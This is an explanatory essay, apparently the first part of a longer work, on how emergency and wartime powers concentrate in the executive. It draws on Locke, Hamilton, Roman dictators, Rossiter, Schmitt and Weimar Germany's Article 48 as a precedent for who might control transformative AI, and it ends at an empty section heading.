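# Emergency and Wartime Concentration of Executive Authority as a Precedent for AI

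## What emergency powers are and why they go to the executive

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only in a crisis. They might let it censor newspapers, detain people without trial, take over factories or make law by decree. To get them, a government usually has to formally declare a state of emergency under existing law, on grounds that can include war, insurrection, an epidemic, a flood or a financial collapse. The powers mostly go to the executive, meaning the president or prime minister, the ministers, and the officials and soldiers who work under them. This pattern may indicate who would end up in control of transformative AI if governments treat its arrival as a crisis.

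Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy, security and government would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whatever kind of system causes them. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so there are always frontier models, but today's lose the label once better ones appear. The difference matters for emergency law because an order has to apply to something that exists. In practice, it would apply to particular frontier models and the companies that own them, possibly well before anyone could say whether those models were transformative.

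### The four parts of an emergency regime

Any set of emergency rules has to settle who declares an emergency, what powers the declaration grants, who uses them, and who ends them. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2024) also ask what conditions must hold before anyone can declare an emergency, and who checks that the government stays within the law while it lasts. Their comparison of constitutions gives an idea of how much the answers vary.

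In 2017, 81 percent of the constitutions with emergency provisions gave the head of state the power to declare an emergency, up from 59 percent in 1950. About a tenth gave it to the whole cabinet. Bjørnskov and Voigt take the rise as a sign of how much depends on a single person. That is probably a bit strong, since in many parliamentary countries the head of state signs on the prime minister's advice. A little over half of the constitutions also require someone else to approve the declaration, most often a chamber of the legislature. The permitted grounds for an emergency have widened too. The average constitution named about one kind of triggering event in 1950 and closer to two in 2011, and a quarter of those in force in 2017 accepted grounds as loose as "general danger".

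The powers that a declaration grants range from a short, detailed list to "all powers necessary". Around 70 percent of constitutions let the government suspend some basic rights, typically the rights to move freely, assemble and strike. Many allow searches without a warrant, the use of soldiers inside the country, or forced loans. Some provisions protect the government itself. Armenia's 1995 constitution, for example, ruled out a vote of no confidence during an emergency. Only 15 percent of emergency provisions in 2017 expressly forbade dissolving the legislature, and politicians have used emergencies to dissolve it and escape its oversight.

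The head of the executive usually uses emergency powers, but the rules can give them to someone else. Under the French state of siege, for example, a large share goes to the army.

An executive who decides when an emergency ends has a reason to prolong it, because ending it means giving up those powers. Time limits address this problem. A Roman dictator's powers lapsed after six months. The modern equivalent is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. In 2017 about 36 percent of constitutions set a time limit and required the legislature's consent to exceed it, roughly twice the share in 1979. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a stricter rule, the "supermajoritarian escalator", under which each extension needs a larger majority than the one before, so that an ever smaller minority can block it.

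### Speed, secrecy, unity and information

The classic justification for executive discretion comes from the English philosopher John Locke, who devoted a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government*, published around 1689, to prerogative, by which he meant the power to act at discretion for the public good, without the authority of a law and sometimes against one. Locke gives the example of a law that forbids pulling down an innocent man's house. If the house next door is burning, demolishing his may save the street, and a ruler who applied the law rigidly would do harm.

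Locke gives two reasons for leaving this power with the executive. The first is that the legislature does not sit all the time and is "usually too numerous, and so too slow". The second is that nobody can foresee every accident and write a law for it in advance. A country can reduce delays by letting parliament meet at short notice or vote remotely, but these changes do much less to help legislators foresee accidents, so Locke's second reason remains stronger today.

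A century later, Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that one person should hold executive power. He was writing in a New York newspaper to persuade readers to accept the proposed United States constitution, which had a single president, and to answer people who wanted a council to share the office. "Decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", he wrote, belong to one person far more than to any larger group. Hamilton expected people of equal rank to disagree, and some to oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it. This is a nuisance in ordinary times, but he thought that in an emergency it could block the government's most important measures or split the country into factions behind rival leaders. He thought the case for a single executive was strongest in war.

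The executive also generally learns of a threat first, because the armed forces, the intelligence services and the ministries report to it. Legislators then hear about the threat from the people who are asking them for new powers, and they have few ways to check what they are told.

The executive can gain power in a crisis without seizing it. According to *Chaos and Rules* (2003), by the legal scholar Oren Gross, an extreme crisis "almost invariably" strengthens the executive at the expense of the other branches and of individual rights, and much of this happens with the other branches' help. When President Franklin Roosevelt sent Congress the Emergency Banking Act in March 1933, legislators had a single copy, which was read aloud to them, and the House held no roll-call vote. After the attacks of September 11th, 2001, the British government introduced a 118-page anti-terrorism bill, and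 the House of Commons passed it in sixteen hours, although another terrorism act had come into force only nine months earlier. Judges also tend to defer to the government in a crisis.

Some of this haste has little to do with the threat. Gross retells a story about the British Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974, which Parliament passed just after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed twenty-one people. Clare Short, then a civil servant, whispered to the man who had drafted the bill that it would do nothing to prevent terrorism. He replied that she knew very well this was not its purpose, which was to appease the opposition and the tabloids. Creating a new power lets a government show that it is acting, and is often easier than finding out why the existing powers were not enough.

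### The objection from error

The qualities that make the executive quick also remove the checks that catch its mistakes. Fewer people examine a fast decision before it takes effect, outsiders cannot correct a secret one, and subordinates may hesitate to contradict a single commander. Hamilton accepted a version of this point, but only for legislatures, where he wrote that speed is "oftener an evil than a benefit" because quarrels between parties encourage deliberation and restrain the majority. He could want both a fast executive and a slow legislature because he expected each to keep to its own work. An emergency regime that lets ministers make law by decree breaks that arrangement by giving the executive lawmaking work that Hamilton wanted done slowly.

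Stephen Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009), an article about the American "war on terror", takes the objection further by denying that handling an emergency well means discarding rules. It opens with his daughter in a coma after a fall and two nurses rushing in to prepare a transfusion. According to a review in the online legal journal Jotwell, Holmes argues that emergency-room staff respond to a disorienting crisis by limiting their own discretion and following protocols strictly, because panic makes instinct unreliable. On this view, people who want to discard the rules have failed to grasp how serious the danger is.

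The analogy is good, but it works best for crises that happen often. Hospitals have protocols for transfusions because they have done many of them and know how they go wrong. A government facing an unprecedented crisis may have no tested procedure to follow, and in that case Locke's point about foresight still holds. But some safeguards need little foresight. A rule that a second person must check the decision, or that the government must give its reasons in writing, is useful in nearly any crisis.

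Locke also saw a slower danger that comes from good rulers. People do not complain when a wise prince goes beyond the law for their benefit, so his powers grow. His successors then claim the same powers as a right of the office and use them for their own ends. Locke quotes a saying that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. A successful use of emergency power therefore does not prove that the power is safe to leave available to later rulers.

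### Transfer of power and narrowing of control

"Power goes to the executive" can describe two different events. Suppose a country with a cabinet of twenty ministers goes to war, and parliament gives the cabinet the right to make law by decree. This is a transfer of power, in which authority moves to the executive from the legislature or, in other cases, from courts or local government. A month later, the prime minister and four colleagues begin to meet every morning and make the decisions themselves, and the other fifteen ministers learn of them from the minutes. Control has now narrowed to fewer people within the executive. Nobody outside the cabinet voted for this second change, and perhaps nobody outside it knows about it.

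Power can move to the executive without fewer people making the decisions, and the reverse is also possible. A cabinet may receive enormous powers and still debate everything together, while a president may exclude most ministers from a decision without gaining any new powers. The safeguards also differ. Time limits, votes and court cases are designed to control the transfer of power to the executive, so a parliament could take its powers back on schedule without ever learning that only five people had been using them.

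Hamilton held the unusual view that power is more dangerous in the hands of a small group than in those of one person. A single leader attracts suspicion and has only his own influence, while the members of a small group can pool theirs, and a clever member can organise them for a common purpose. He cited the Decemvirs, ten magistrates who usurped power in early Rome, and thought they were more dangerous together than any one of them would have been alone. A group also makes it hard to assign blame, since each member can claim that the others overruled him. By this reasoning, the five ministers are about the worst arrangement possible, because they are few enough to conspire and numerous enough to blame one another.

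However, Hamilton's preference for one person depends on the public being able to watch that person closely. Governments appeal to his argument most often in emergencies, when it is weakest. Emergencies often bring censorship and official secrecy, so the public may see very little of what its leaders do, whether there is one or five.

Narrowing is also hard to measure. Bjørnskov and Voigt can record who has the right to declare an emergency because constitutions specify it, but they know of no dataset that tracks changes in who exercises the powers, so that evidence has to come mainly from the histories of particular governments.

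### Three legal designs

Countries have also disagreed about where emergency powers should come from. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* (2008), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Law and Politics*, sorts the usual answers into two camps. Legalists want the state to meet a crisis by lawful means, under various constraints. Extralegalists think a serious enough crisis calls for action outside the law. Legalists can put the powers in either the constitution or ordinary statutes, so there are three designs in all.

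Most constitutions now have emergency clauses. These set the rules before a crisis, when nobody knows who will benefit, and a government cannot easily change them during one. But some clauses are stricter than others. Bjørnskov and Voigt score constitutions from 0 to 1 by how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. Ghana's 1957 constitution, which did not let the executive declare an emergency alone, scored 0.14. Its 1969 constitution, which let the head of government do so on broader grounds and suspend basic rights, scored 0.51. The average score is 0.31 for both democracies and autocracies, so the text of the clause is a poor guide to how free a country is. A clause may also have little effect if the ruler ignores it.

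With emergency statutes, the legislature passes ordinary laws in advance that the executive can activate later. The United States relies heavily on this design. A president can unlock more than 130 special authorities by declaring a national emergency, according to *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024), a guide by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits. Statutes let the legislature tailor each power to a particular kind of emergency and amend it as it learns. Their weakness is that the method of ending an emergency may fail while the method of starting one still works. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that kind of "legislative veto" unconstitutional. The president can still declare an emergency, but to end one, Congress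 now has to pass a measure that the president can veto.

The remaining design leaves the law as it is and expects officials to break it when they must. Gross defends a version he calls the Extra-Legal Measures model. His test case is a prisoner who has hidden a bomb in a crowded shopping mall, and police who are sure that only torture will make her reveal where it is. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute, but he expects the police to break it anyway. Under his model, they must then openly admit what they did, and the public decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to punish them or ratify their actions. Punishment might mean prosecution, a civil suit or the loss of office. Ratification might be a law granting immunity, or the re-election of a president who gave the order. Officials cannot know the verdict beforehand, and Gross thinks the risk will make them hesitate.

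Gross prefers this to writing exceptions into the law because exceptions spread. Police use terrorism powers against ordinary criminals, courts cite emergency rulings in ordinary cases, and the measures outlast the crisis. (The German jurist Carl Schmitt also placed the exception outside ordinary law, but drew much more authoritarian conclusions from it.) Gross regards Locke as a forerunner who did not go far enough. For Locke, an illegal act that serves the public good is legitimate from the start, because the people have tacitly accepted such acts in advance. If they think the ruler has abused the power, there is "no judge on earth" to settle the dispute, and their only remedy is revolt. Gross wants the public to decide explicitly on each act afterward.

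The public might not judge well, because it has to learn what officials did and may have to decide while still frightened and strongly behind the government. Gross's own leading example is imperfect because the official made his admission in a private letter. In it, President Thomas Jefferson wrote that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, which added a huge western territory to the United States, went beyond the federal government's constitutional powers, and that Congress must ratify it and pay for it. By contrast, President James Madison refused to ratify General Andrew Jackson's actions in New Orleans in 1815, when Jackson ignored a judge's writ of habeas corpus and locked up the judge. Jackson paid a $1,000 fine himself, which Congress refunded with interest twenty-nine years later.

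## The Roman dictatorship and Carl Schmitt's theory of the exception

More than two thousand years ago, the Roman Republic's constitution provided for emergency power through an office called the dictatorship. The word "dictator", which only later came to mean a tyrant, referred to a lawful official who took on one task and left office when he had finished it.

Rome normally divided and limited executive power. Two consuls held office for a year, and each could veto the other. The tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, could block both consuls, and a citizen could appeal a serious sentence to an assembly. These rules kept anyone from becoming king, but they also allowed two commanders to disagree during an invasion.

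The Romans appointed dictators often. The historian Mark Wilson, in *Dictator* (2021), counts at least 85 uses of the office over three centuries. The political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), puts the total at about ninety, about fifty of them for war. The details of the early cases are unreliable, because by the time the Romans began to write their history, no one alive could remember a military dictatorship.

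### How Rome made and unmade a dictator

The process usually began in the Senate, the council that advised Rome's officials. When the senators thought the year's officials could not cope with a danger, they asked the consuls to name a dictator. The consuls acted together or drew lots for the right to choose, and the consul who named the dictator used religious rites that only a consul could perform. Neither his colleague nor the tribunes could veto the choice. An assembly then passed a law that conferred the dictator's powers and defined his task. According to Rossiter, all this rarely took more than two or three days.

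A consul could not name himself dictator, so he had less reason to exaggerate a danger, since doing so would give him a superior instead of new powers. He normally picked a man who held no other office at the time, and after about 300 BC most dictators were former consuls. The ban on naming himself did not guarantee a good choice. In 249 BC the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just lost a naval battle, named a low-born subordinate of his own, who resigned amid the outrage.

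Each dictator had a specific task. At first this meant fighting a war or putting down civil unrest, but later dictators also held elections while the consuls were away, or presided over festivals. In 363 BC Rome appointed Lucius Manlius to hammer a ceremonial nail into a temple wall, a rite meant to end a plague. Manlius treated the appointment as a military command and began to raise troops for a war against a neighbouring people. The tribunes all opposed him and forced him to resign, and he faced prosecution the following year.

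The dictator had enormous power within his task. A consul needed the Senate's order to raise more than four legions, while a dictator could call up every man in Rome. He could execute people who endangered the state, and his decrees had the force of law while he held office. The consuls stayed in their posts but took his orders. But he had to ask the Senate for money, could not start an offensive war, and had no authority over civil lawsuits.

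Historians disagree about what other limits a Roman dictator faced. According to Rossiter, dictators answered to nobody until about 300 BC, when citizens won the right to appeal against their sentences. Other scholars think that the tribunes kept their veto throughout and that a dictator could face trial after he left office.

Scholars also disagree about the best-known limit, the six-month term. Rossiter traces it to the early Romans' practice of fighting only in summer, and he writes that no dictator broke it in the office's three centuries. Some historians now doubt that it was a fixed rule. Recorded practice does not always fit it, and the Roman historian Livy describes a dictator who objected that a six-month limit was unorthodox. The custom of resigning as soon as the job was done may have mattered more, since most dictators seem to have left as quickly as they could.

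When Rome appointed a dictator, the executive gained some power because the Senate and the courts lost part of their control over it. The larger change was that executive authority passed from two consuls, who could veto each other, to one man. Rome did this openly and by law, so everybody knew who was in charge and what he was supposed to do.

### The limits that Sulla and Caesar removed

Rome appointed its last dictator of the traditional kind in 202 BC, and the office then stayed vacant for 120 years. Rome's wars had become long and distant, so a commander with a short term was of little use, and the Senate preferred to extend the terms of ordinary commanders.

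Lucius Cornelius Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, revived the dictatorship in 82 BC. With the consuls absent from the city, he induced an assembly to pass a law making him dictator. Arranging his own appointment removed the rule that somebody else must choose the dictator. His task, to write laws and reconstitute the state, was so broad that it hardly limited him. The law also gave him immunity for everything he had done and would do. He used the office to kill his enemies and rewrite the constitution, and he held it for far longer than the customary six months. He did eventually resign, in keeping with the old custom.

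Julius Caesar turned the dictatorship from a short appointment into a lifetime office. His first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days and looked fairly traditional, because he used it to hold elections. He then held the office for about a year, and in 46 BC he received a ten-year term. Early in 44 BC he became dictator for life, and a group of senators assassinated him within weeks. Mark Antony, who had been Caesar's deputy, then passed a law that abolished the office and made it a crime even to propose a new dictator.

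Abolishing the dictatorship did not bring the Republic back. In 22 BC a delegation of senators begged Augustus, Rome's first emperor, to become dictator. He refused because he already had all the power he needed and the title would only have made people hate him.

The long gap between dictatorships probably made it easier for Sulla and Caesar to ignore the old restraints. Many of these were customs, and nobody alive in 82 BC had seen a dictator follow them. Custom may weaken with disuse in a way that a written time limit does not. But Sulla had an army, and it isn't clear that a written limit would have stopped him.

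### Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship

Rossiter asked whether a modern democracy could have something like the early Roman dictatorship. He studied how Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed in crises up to 1945, and concluded that no democracy could survive without some form of temporary concentrated rule. He argued that democratic government is built for peaceful conditions and often can't cope with a great crisis, so during one the government needs more power and the people will have fewer rights. He called this constitutional dictatorship, and held that its only legitimate purpose was to end the crisis and restore normal government.

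He was well aware that this could go wrong, and he proposed eleven criteria for judging any particular case. The main ones are these:

- A constitutional dictatorship should begin only if it is necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
- The people who will use the powers should not decide when the dictatorship begins or when it ends.
- Whoever starts it should make specific provision for ending it.
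- Every use of emergency power should have a basis in the constitution or the law.
- The government should not invade any right or change any procedure more than the crisis requires, and none of its measures should be permanent.
- Officials should answer afterwards for what they did.
- When the crisis ends, the country should return as completely as possible to the way it was governed before.

Rossiter took the ban on self-appointment directly from Rome, and he admitted that modern governments mostly ignore it. A legislature may have the formal right to declare an emergency, but when the executive controls a disciplined majority there, the vote is hardly an independent check. He complained that in the United States, the president can activate most presidential emergency powers by proclaiming an emergency alone. Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered the greatest of all constitutional dictators,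 appointed himself. Rossiter excused this because he thought Lincoln had no alternative, but a worse president would also claim to have none.

Requiring a legal basis for emergency powers raises the question of how much power the law should grant. If it grants too little, officials will break the law in a crisis and people will lose respect for it, but if it grants too much, governments start using emergency powers whenever they face a hard problem. Rossiter thought Germany had made the second mistake between 1919 and 1933, when dictatorship was "simply too easy a matter". He had no formula for the right amount, and left each country to judge its own needs and the strength of its democracy.

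Rossiter's own history suggests that no country has ever completely met his last criterion, a full return to normal. He found that every constitutional government that had used emergency powers came out permanently changed, and always with a stronger state. His criteria are probably most useful as a checklist for legislators and voters, since he thought that courts were powerless to restrain an executive in a crisis and looked to the legislature to do it. William Quirk, who introduced a new edition in 2002, noticed that most of the criteria assume the crisis will end, but the American government had just begun a war on terrorism that it expected to last indefinitely.

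### Carl Schmitt and two kinds of dictatorship

Rossiter assumed that carefully designed laws can control emergency power. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a conservative German professor of constitutional law, denied that law could ever fully control it.

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933. He publicly defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. He lost his leading position among Nazi lawyers in 1936, after academic rivals attacked him as an opportunist. In a foreword to the English edition of Schmitt's *Political Theology*, the political theorist Tracy Strong notes that Schmitt later said he "renounced the devil" in 1936. But he never showed much remorse, and he did not get another academic post after the war.

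Scholars still argue about why Schmitt came to support the Nazis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes that he had not supported them before Hitler came to power, and that some biographers attribute the change to ambition. Others make a strong case that his antisemitism and hostility to liberalism had prepared him for it. His motives matter a great deal for judging him, and they are a good reason to ask what purpose his ideas served. But they do not settle whether his argument about emergencies, which he published more than ten years earlier, is sound, and the objections to that argument do not depend on what he did in the 1930s.

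In *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt divided dictatorships by what they do to the constitution. A commissarial dictator gets his power from an existing constitution and suspends parts of it in order to restore it. A sovereign dictator uses a crisis to abolish the constitution and make way for one he considers the true one. The early Roman dictators were commissarial. So were the agents whom absolute monarchs later sent out with extraordinary powers, since the monarch could always recall them. In Schmitt's account, the sovereign kind appeared with the French Revolution, when governments ruled by force in the name of the people while they prepared a new order. He classed the German president's emergency powers under Article 48 of the 1919 constitution as commissarial.

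Sulla is hard to classify because he took office through a vote, as a commissarial dictator might, but his task was to reconstitute the state. Schmitt's distinction depends on the dictator's purpose, which outsiders may not discover until it is too late, because a ruler who intends to replace the constitution has good reason to say he is saving it. Rossiter's criteria help here because they use facts that people can observe, such as who chose the ruler and whether his powers have an end date.

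A sovereign dictator claims to represent the people, but they have no procedure for authorising him, because the old constitution has gone and the new one is not yet in force. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Schmitt thought this was no obstacle, because a people exists as a political group before it has any constitution and can give itself a new one. But this lets the dictator claim the people's support without any procedure that could prove him wrong.

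### The argument of *Political Theology*

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) begins with his most famous sentence, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "exception," or "state of exception," to mean a situation in which the whole legal order is suspended but the state continues to exist and people still obey its orders. This is more extreme than a state of emergency, which the law provides for, and Schmitt stated explicitly that not every emergency decree or police measure counts. Deciding on the exception means judging that one exists and choosing what to do about it.

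His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation.
2. No rule can list in advance every case in which normality has failed, or describe what each case will require.
3. Someone must therefore decide whether the situation is normal and, if it is not, what to do.
4. That person is the sovereign, and the law cannot limit the decision.

There is much truth in Schmitt's claim that rules presuppose normal conditions. He wrote, "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos." An election law depends on voters being able to reach the polling stations, and a deadline for filing a lawsuit depends on the courts being open. If officials keep applying ordinary rules when such conditions no longer hold, the results may be arbitrary and may worsen the crisis.

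However, many rules are written for abnormal situations. Armies have laws of war, and most countries have statutes about floods and epidemics. The Roman dictatorship was a set of rules for times when the ordinary ones were not enough. A crisis also tends to disable some laws and leave others in place, so a government that cannot hold an election this month can still pay pensions and prosecute burglars. Schmitt's premise shows that particular rules can fail, but he needs the stronger claim that the legal order can fail as a whole, which happens much less often.

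Schmitt's theory also has difficulty with countries where nobody could suspend the entire law. These seem to include many Western democracies today, which plainly have functioning legal systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Schmitt cannot plausibly mean that law never exists without a sovereign. He must mean that law loses its legitimacy when nobody guarantees normal conditions, which is much harder to establish.

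The strongest part of Schmitt's argument is his point that the law cannot list every emergency in advance. Locke similarly remarked that nobody can foresee every accident, and Schmitt extends the point to the measures needed in response. But instead of writing a list, lawmakers can set a general standard, such as "grave danger to the public", and leave someone to apply it. Courts do this every day when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and nobody thinks the driver's case falls outside the law because Parliament did not foresee it.

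It follows that somebody has to exercise judgement, but not that this has to be one person or that the person stands above the law. A legal system has rules about who may decide as well as rules about what people may do, so a constitution can assign a decision whose content it cannot predict. Schmitt concedes part of this when he writes that the most a constitution can do is indicate who may act in such a case. That is already quite a lot, because a constitution that can choose the decision-maker can choose two, or require one to get the other's consent.

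### An unforeseen danger and unlimited power

Schmitt concludes that because nobody can anticipate an extreme emergency, the power to deal with it "must necessarily be unlimited". This does not follow, because a person can have wide discretion over how to respond and still face firm limits. For example, a ship's owners cannot foresee every storm, so they let the captain throw cargo overboard, but he still has to return the ship.

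A constitution can likewise leave most measures open and forbid a few, such as dissolving the legislature, cancelling the next election or rewriting the constitution. Its drafters can write these prohibitions without knowing whether the next crisis will be a war or an epidemic. The Senate's control of money constrained every Roman dictator, whatever enemy he was fighting.

Schmitt could answer that a forbidden measure might someday be the only way to save the state. That is possible, but a ruler with unlimited power might also destroy the constitution he was supposed to protect, as Caesar arguably did. Judging whether limits or their absence have done more damage requires historical evidence, not just the observation that emergencies are unpredictable.

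### Kelsen and Heller

Schmitt's main opponent in *Political Theology* was Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had helped draft his country's 1920 constitution. Kelsen argued that the state is identical with its legal order. An official's command counts as an act of the state because a legal rule authorises it. A higher rule authorises that one, and so on up to a basic norm that jurists must presuppose. On this view, no sovereign can be the ultimate source of law, because a ruler's orders have no legal authority unless a law authorises them.

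Schmitt thought that Kelsen had no idea what to do with the exception. If a legal system is a closed structure of rules, he asked, how can it suspend itself? Kelsen's approach suggests that a rule letting the president restrict public meetings for a month only qualifies another rule, like an exception in a tax code, so the system has not suspended itself. If the president acts without such a rule, he has acted illegally, even if he was right to do it. Gross's model of openly admitted illegality starts from this point. Kelsen also suspected that people who insist that the state must survive usually mean that it must survive in the form they prefer.

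Kelsen's theory is weak in that it does little to explain why people obey the law. He deliberately left that question to sociology to keep legal theory pure. But he accepted that a legal order is valid only while people generally comply with it, which concedes part of Schmitt's opening premise.

Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist, disagreed with both of them. In 1932 he and Schmitt argued on opposite sides of a court case about the removal of Prussia's elected government. Heller agreed with Schmitt that a legal order depends on real power and on people deciding how to apply its rules. But he thought Schmitt had mistaken one organ of the state for the sovereign. For Heller, sovereignty in a democracy belonged to the people organised as a state. An official who handles an emergency acts for them, and his authority comes only from the constitution and the citizens who sustain it. Heller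 also held that basic principles of justice bind the sovereign, because people do not keep obeying a power they regard as lawless.

Heller's argument seems stronger than Schmitt's, because even a leader who declares an exception needs soldiers, officials and a fair part of the public to go along with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that a sovereign who ignored prevailing attitudes could hardly have the power to suspend the law. It adds that the need for a decision is greatest in a divided society, where people do not agree on what counts as normal, so the sovereign will have to side with one group and suppress the other. Heller's account is less comforting in such a society, because there may be no united people for the official to represent.

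### Can one person declare and another rule?

George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, identifies three questions in Schmitt's theory: who decides that an exception exists, who decides what to do about it, and who decides that order has returned. Schmitt assigns all three decisions to the sovereign. In Rome, the Senate and a consul decided that the city needed a dictator, the dictator chose the measures, and custom, which the tribunes could enforce, determined when he left office. Schmitt did not regard the Roman dictator as a sovereign, because the dictator's power was delegated and temporary. Rome therefore looks like a counterexample, since it dealt with extreme dangers for three centuries without giving all three decisions to one man.

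Schmitt's best reply is that a division of roles works only until the people who hold them disagree. He took the idea from the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin. Bodin thought that if a prince had to consult a senate before setting a law aside, sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes the people, which he considered absurd. Suppose the Senate says the war is over, and the dictator, camped outside the city with his army, says it is not. Schmitt would say that whichever of them prevails was the sovereign all along, and that the procedure had merely hidden the fact. He wrote that time limits and mutual controls make the question of sovereignty less significant but do not eliminate it.

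This reply is better than the argument from unforeseeable events because it would apply even if lawmakers could predict every crisis. Roman history both supports it and shows its weakness. In 363 BC a dictator who wanted to fight a war lost to the tribunes, who had no army. In 82 BC Sulla, a general with an army, got what he wanted. If the sovereign is whoever prevails, then the tribunes were sovereign in 363 and Sulla was in 82, and nobody could have been sure of either result beforehand. Such a definition can describe the outcome of a struggle, but a soldier could not use it during the struggle to decide whose orders he ought to follow.

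This argument also treats winning as proof of a right to win. Later in the book, Schmitt repeats Rousseau's observation that a robber's pistol is also a form of power, and agrees that power by itself proves nothing in law. By that standard, Sulla's victory proves only that he was able to ignore the rules.

The reply still holds as a warning about enforcement. Separating the power to declare an emergency from the power to rule during it protects a country only as long as soldiers and officials are loyal to that arrangement rather than to the ruler. Some later writers, including the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, have used Schmitt to argue for a much less constrained executive. But one could equally conclude that the loyalty of the people who carry out orders is the most important safeguard, and that a constitution should avoid making those people depend on one man.

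### Agamben and the permanent exception

Schmitt considered the exception rare, and it interested him because it revealed who really held power. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues in *State of Exception* (2005) that governments since the First World War have made it a normal technique of rule. He describes parliaments handing lawmaking to ministers, temporary measures staying in force, and groups of people losing the protection of ordinary law. His leading contemporary example is the treatment of prisoners in the American war on terrorism. According to Strong, some of them had in effect no legal status, "not even that of a person charged with a crime".

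Rossiter had feared something similar in 1948, when he wrote that in the atomic age the use of emergency powers might become "the rule and not the exception". He still believed that better rules could contain the danger. If Agamben is right, Rossiter's main test, the return to normal government, no longer means much, because normal government already relies on exceptional powers.

One criticism is that Agamben applies the idea of the exception to too many different things. Holding a prisoner beyond the reach of any court is close to what Schmitt described. But Schmitt would not have used the term for a statute that lets a minister close schools for six weeks, with a vote at the end and judges who can strike down the minister's orders. Treating both as the same condition makes it hard to explain why the prisoner is so much worse off than the pupils, or which safeguards made the difference.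 Agamben also relies on selected examples of emergencies that never ended, so we cannot learn from them how many others did end.

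## Emergency decrees in Weimar Germany, 1919–1933

Presidents of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, used Article 48 of the 1919 constitution for both temporary and lasting emergency measures. In September 1923 Friedrich Ebert declared a state of emergency to deal with threatened uprisings and a collapsing currency, and he lifted it about five months later. In February 1933 his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, signed a decree that suspended civil liberties and stayed in force until 1945.

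### What Article 48 allowed

Article 48 gave its main powers to the president, whom voters elected directly to a seven-year term. If public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, he could take the measures needed to restore them, with the army's help if necessary. He could also suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property. A separate paragraph let him use force against any German state that neglected its legal duties.

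Article 48 did not mention lawmaking, but governments and most lawyers came to accept that the "measures" it allowed included decrees with the force of law, even on taxes and wages. A power meant for dealing with riots therefore also covered economic policy.

Every decree needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister, and the president had to report it at once to the Reichstag, the national parliament. The Reichstag could revoke it by a simple majority, and the president could not veto the revocation. On paper, this gave the Reichstag a stronger check than the American Congress has today.

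Two other articles weakened it. Article 53 let the president appoint and dismiss the chancellor, so he could look for one who would sign. Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same cause, and an election had to follow within sixty days. A history of the republic that Ernst Piper wrote in 2021 for the bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, includes a diagram of how governments combined these powers after 1930:

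1. The government brings a disputed bill to the Reichstag.
2. The Reichstag rejects it.
3. At the government's request, the president issues the bill as an emergency decree.
4. The Reichstag demands the decree's repeal.
5. The president dissolves the Reichstag and puts the decree back into force.
6. Until the election, the government rules by decree with practically no control.

According to the diagram's caption, this combination was ultimately unconstitutional. The threat of dissolution was often enough, since deputies who expected to lose their seats had good reason to leave a decree in force.

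Article 48 also provided for a law to settle the details, which might have closed the gap, but the Reichstag never passed one. Hindenburg objected to a draft in 1926, and deputies were still asking for the law in 1932, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, an online copy of the Reichstag's index entry on emergency rule.

### Ebert's decrees

Ebert, a Social Democrat who was president from 1919 to 1925, used Article 48 well over a hundred times. He faced his hardest test in the autumn of 1923, when French and Belgian troops were occupying the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, and the currency had lost nearly all its value. Communists had joined the governments of Saxony and Thuringia, while Bavaria's right-wing government was defying Berlin. Ebert gave executive power over the whole country to the defence minister. After Adolf Hitler attempted a coup in Munich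 on 8 November, Ebert transferred that power to General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army. Seeckt was ambitious and disliked the republic, but he gave the power back early in 1924.

Ebert's government treated its opponents unequally. It sent troops into Saxony and removed the elected government there, but it did not send them against Bavaria, where the army's loyalty was in doubt.

Article 48 was also only partly responsible for the republic's survival. A general strike defeated the right-wing Kapp Putsch in 1920, and Bavarian police stopped Hitler's march in Munich in 1923. The cabinet did much of the work of stabilising the currency under enabling acts, laws by which the Reichstag let it make law for a limited time. The Reichstag passed two of these in late 1923, each by the two-thirds majority needed to depart from the constitution.

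Some of Ebert's practices later helped people who wanted to weaken parliament. In March 1924 he dissolved the Reichstag because a majority insisted on changing decrees the government had issued under the enabling acts. He had also used Article 48 for economic matters such as coinage and the surrender of foreign assets. According to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, seven of his decrees from 1923 and 1924 remained in force until March 1931. Locke's warning about good princes fits Ebert fairly well, because he used wide powers to defend the republic and left his successor precedents for using them differently.

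### Brüning's government by decree

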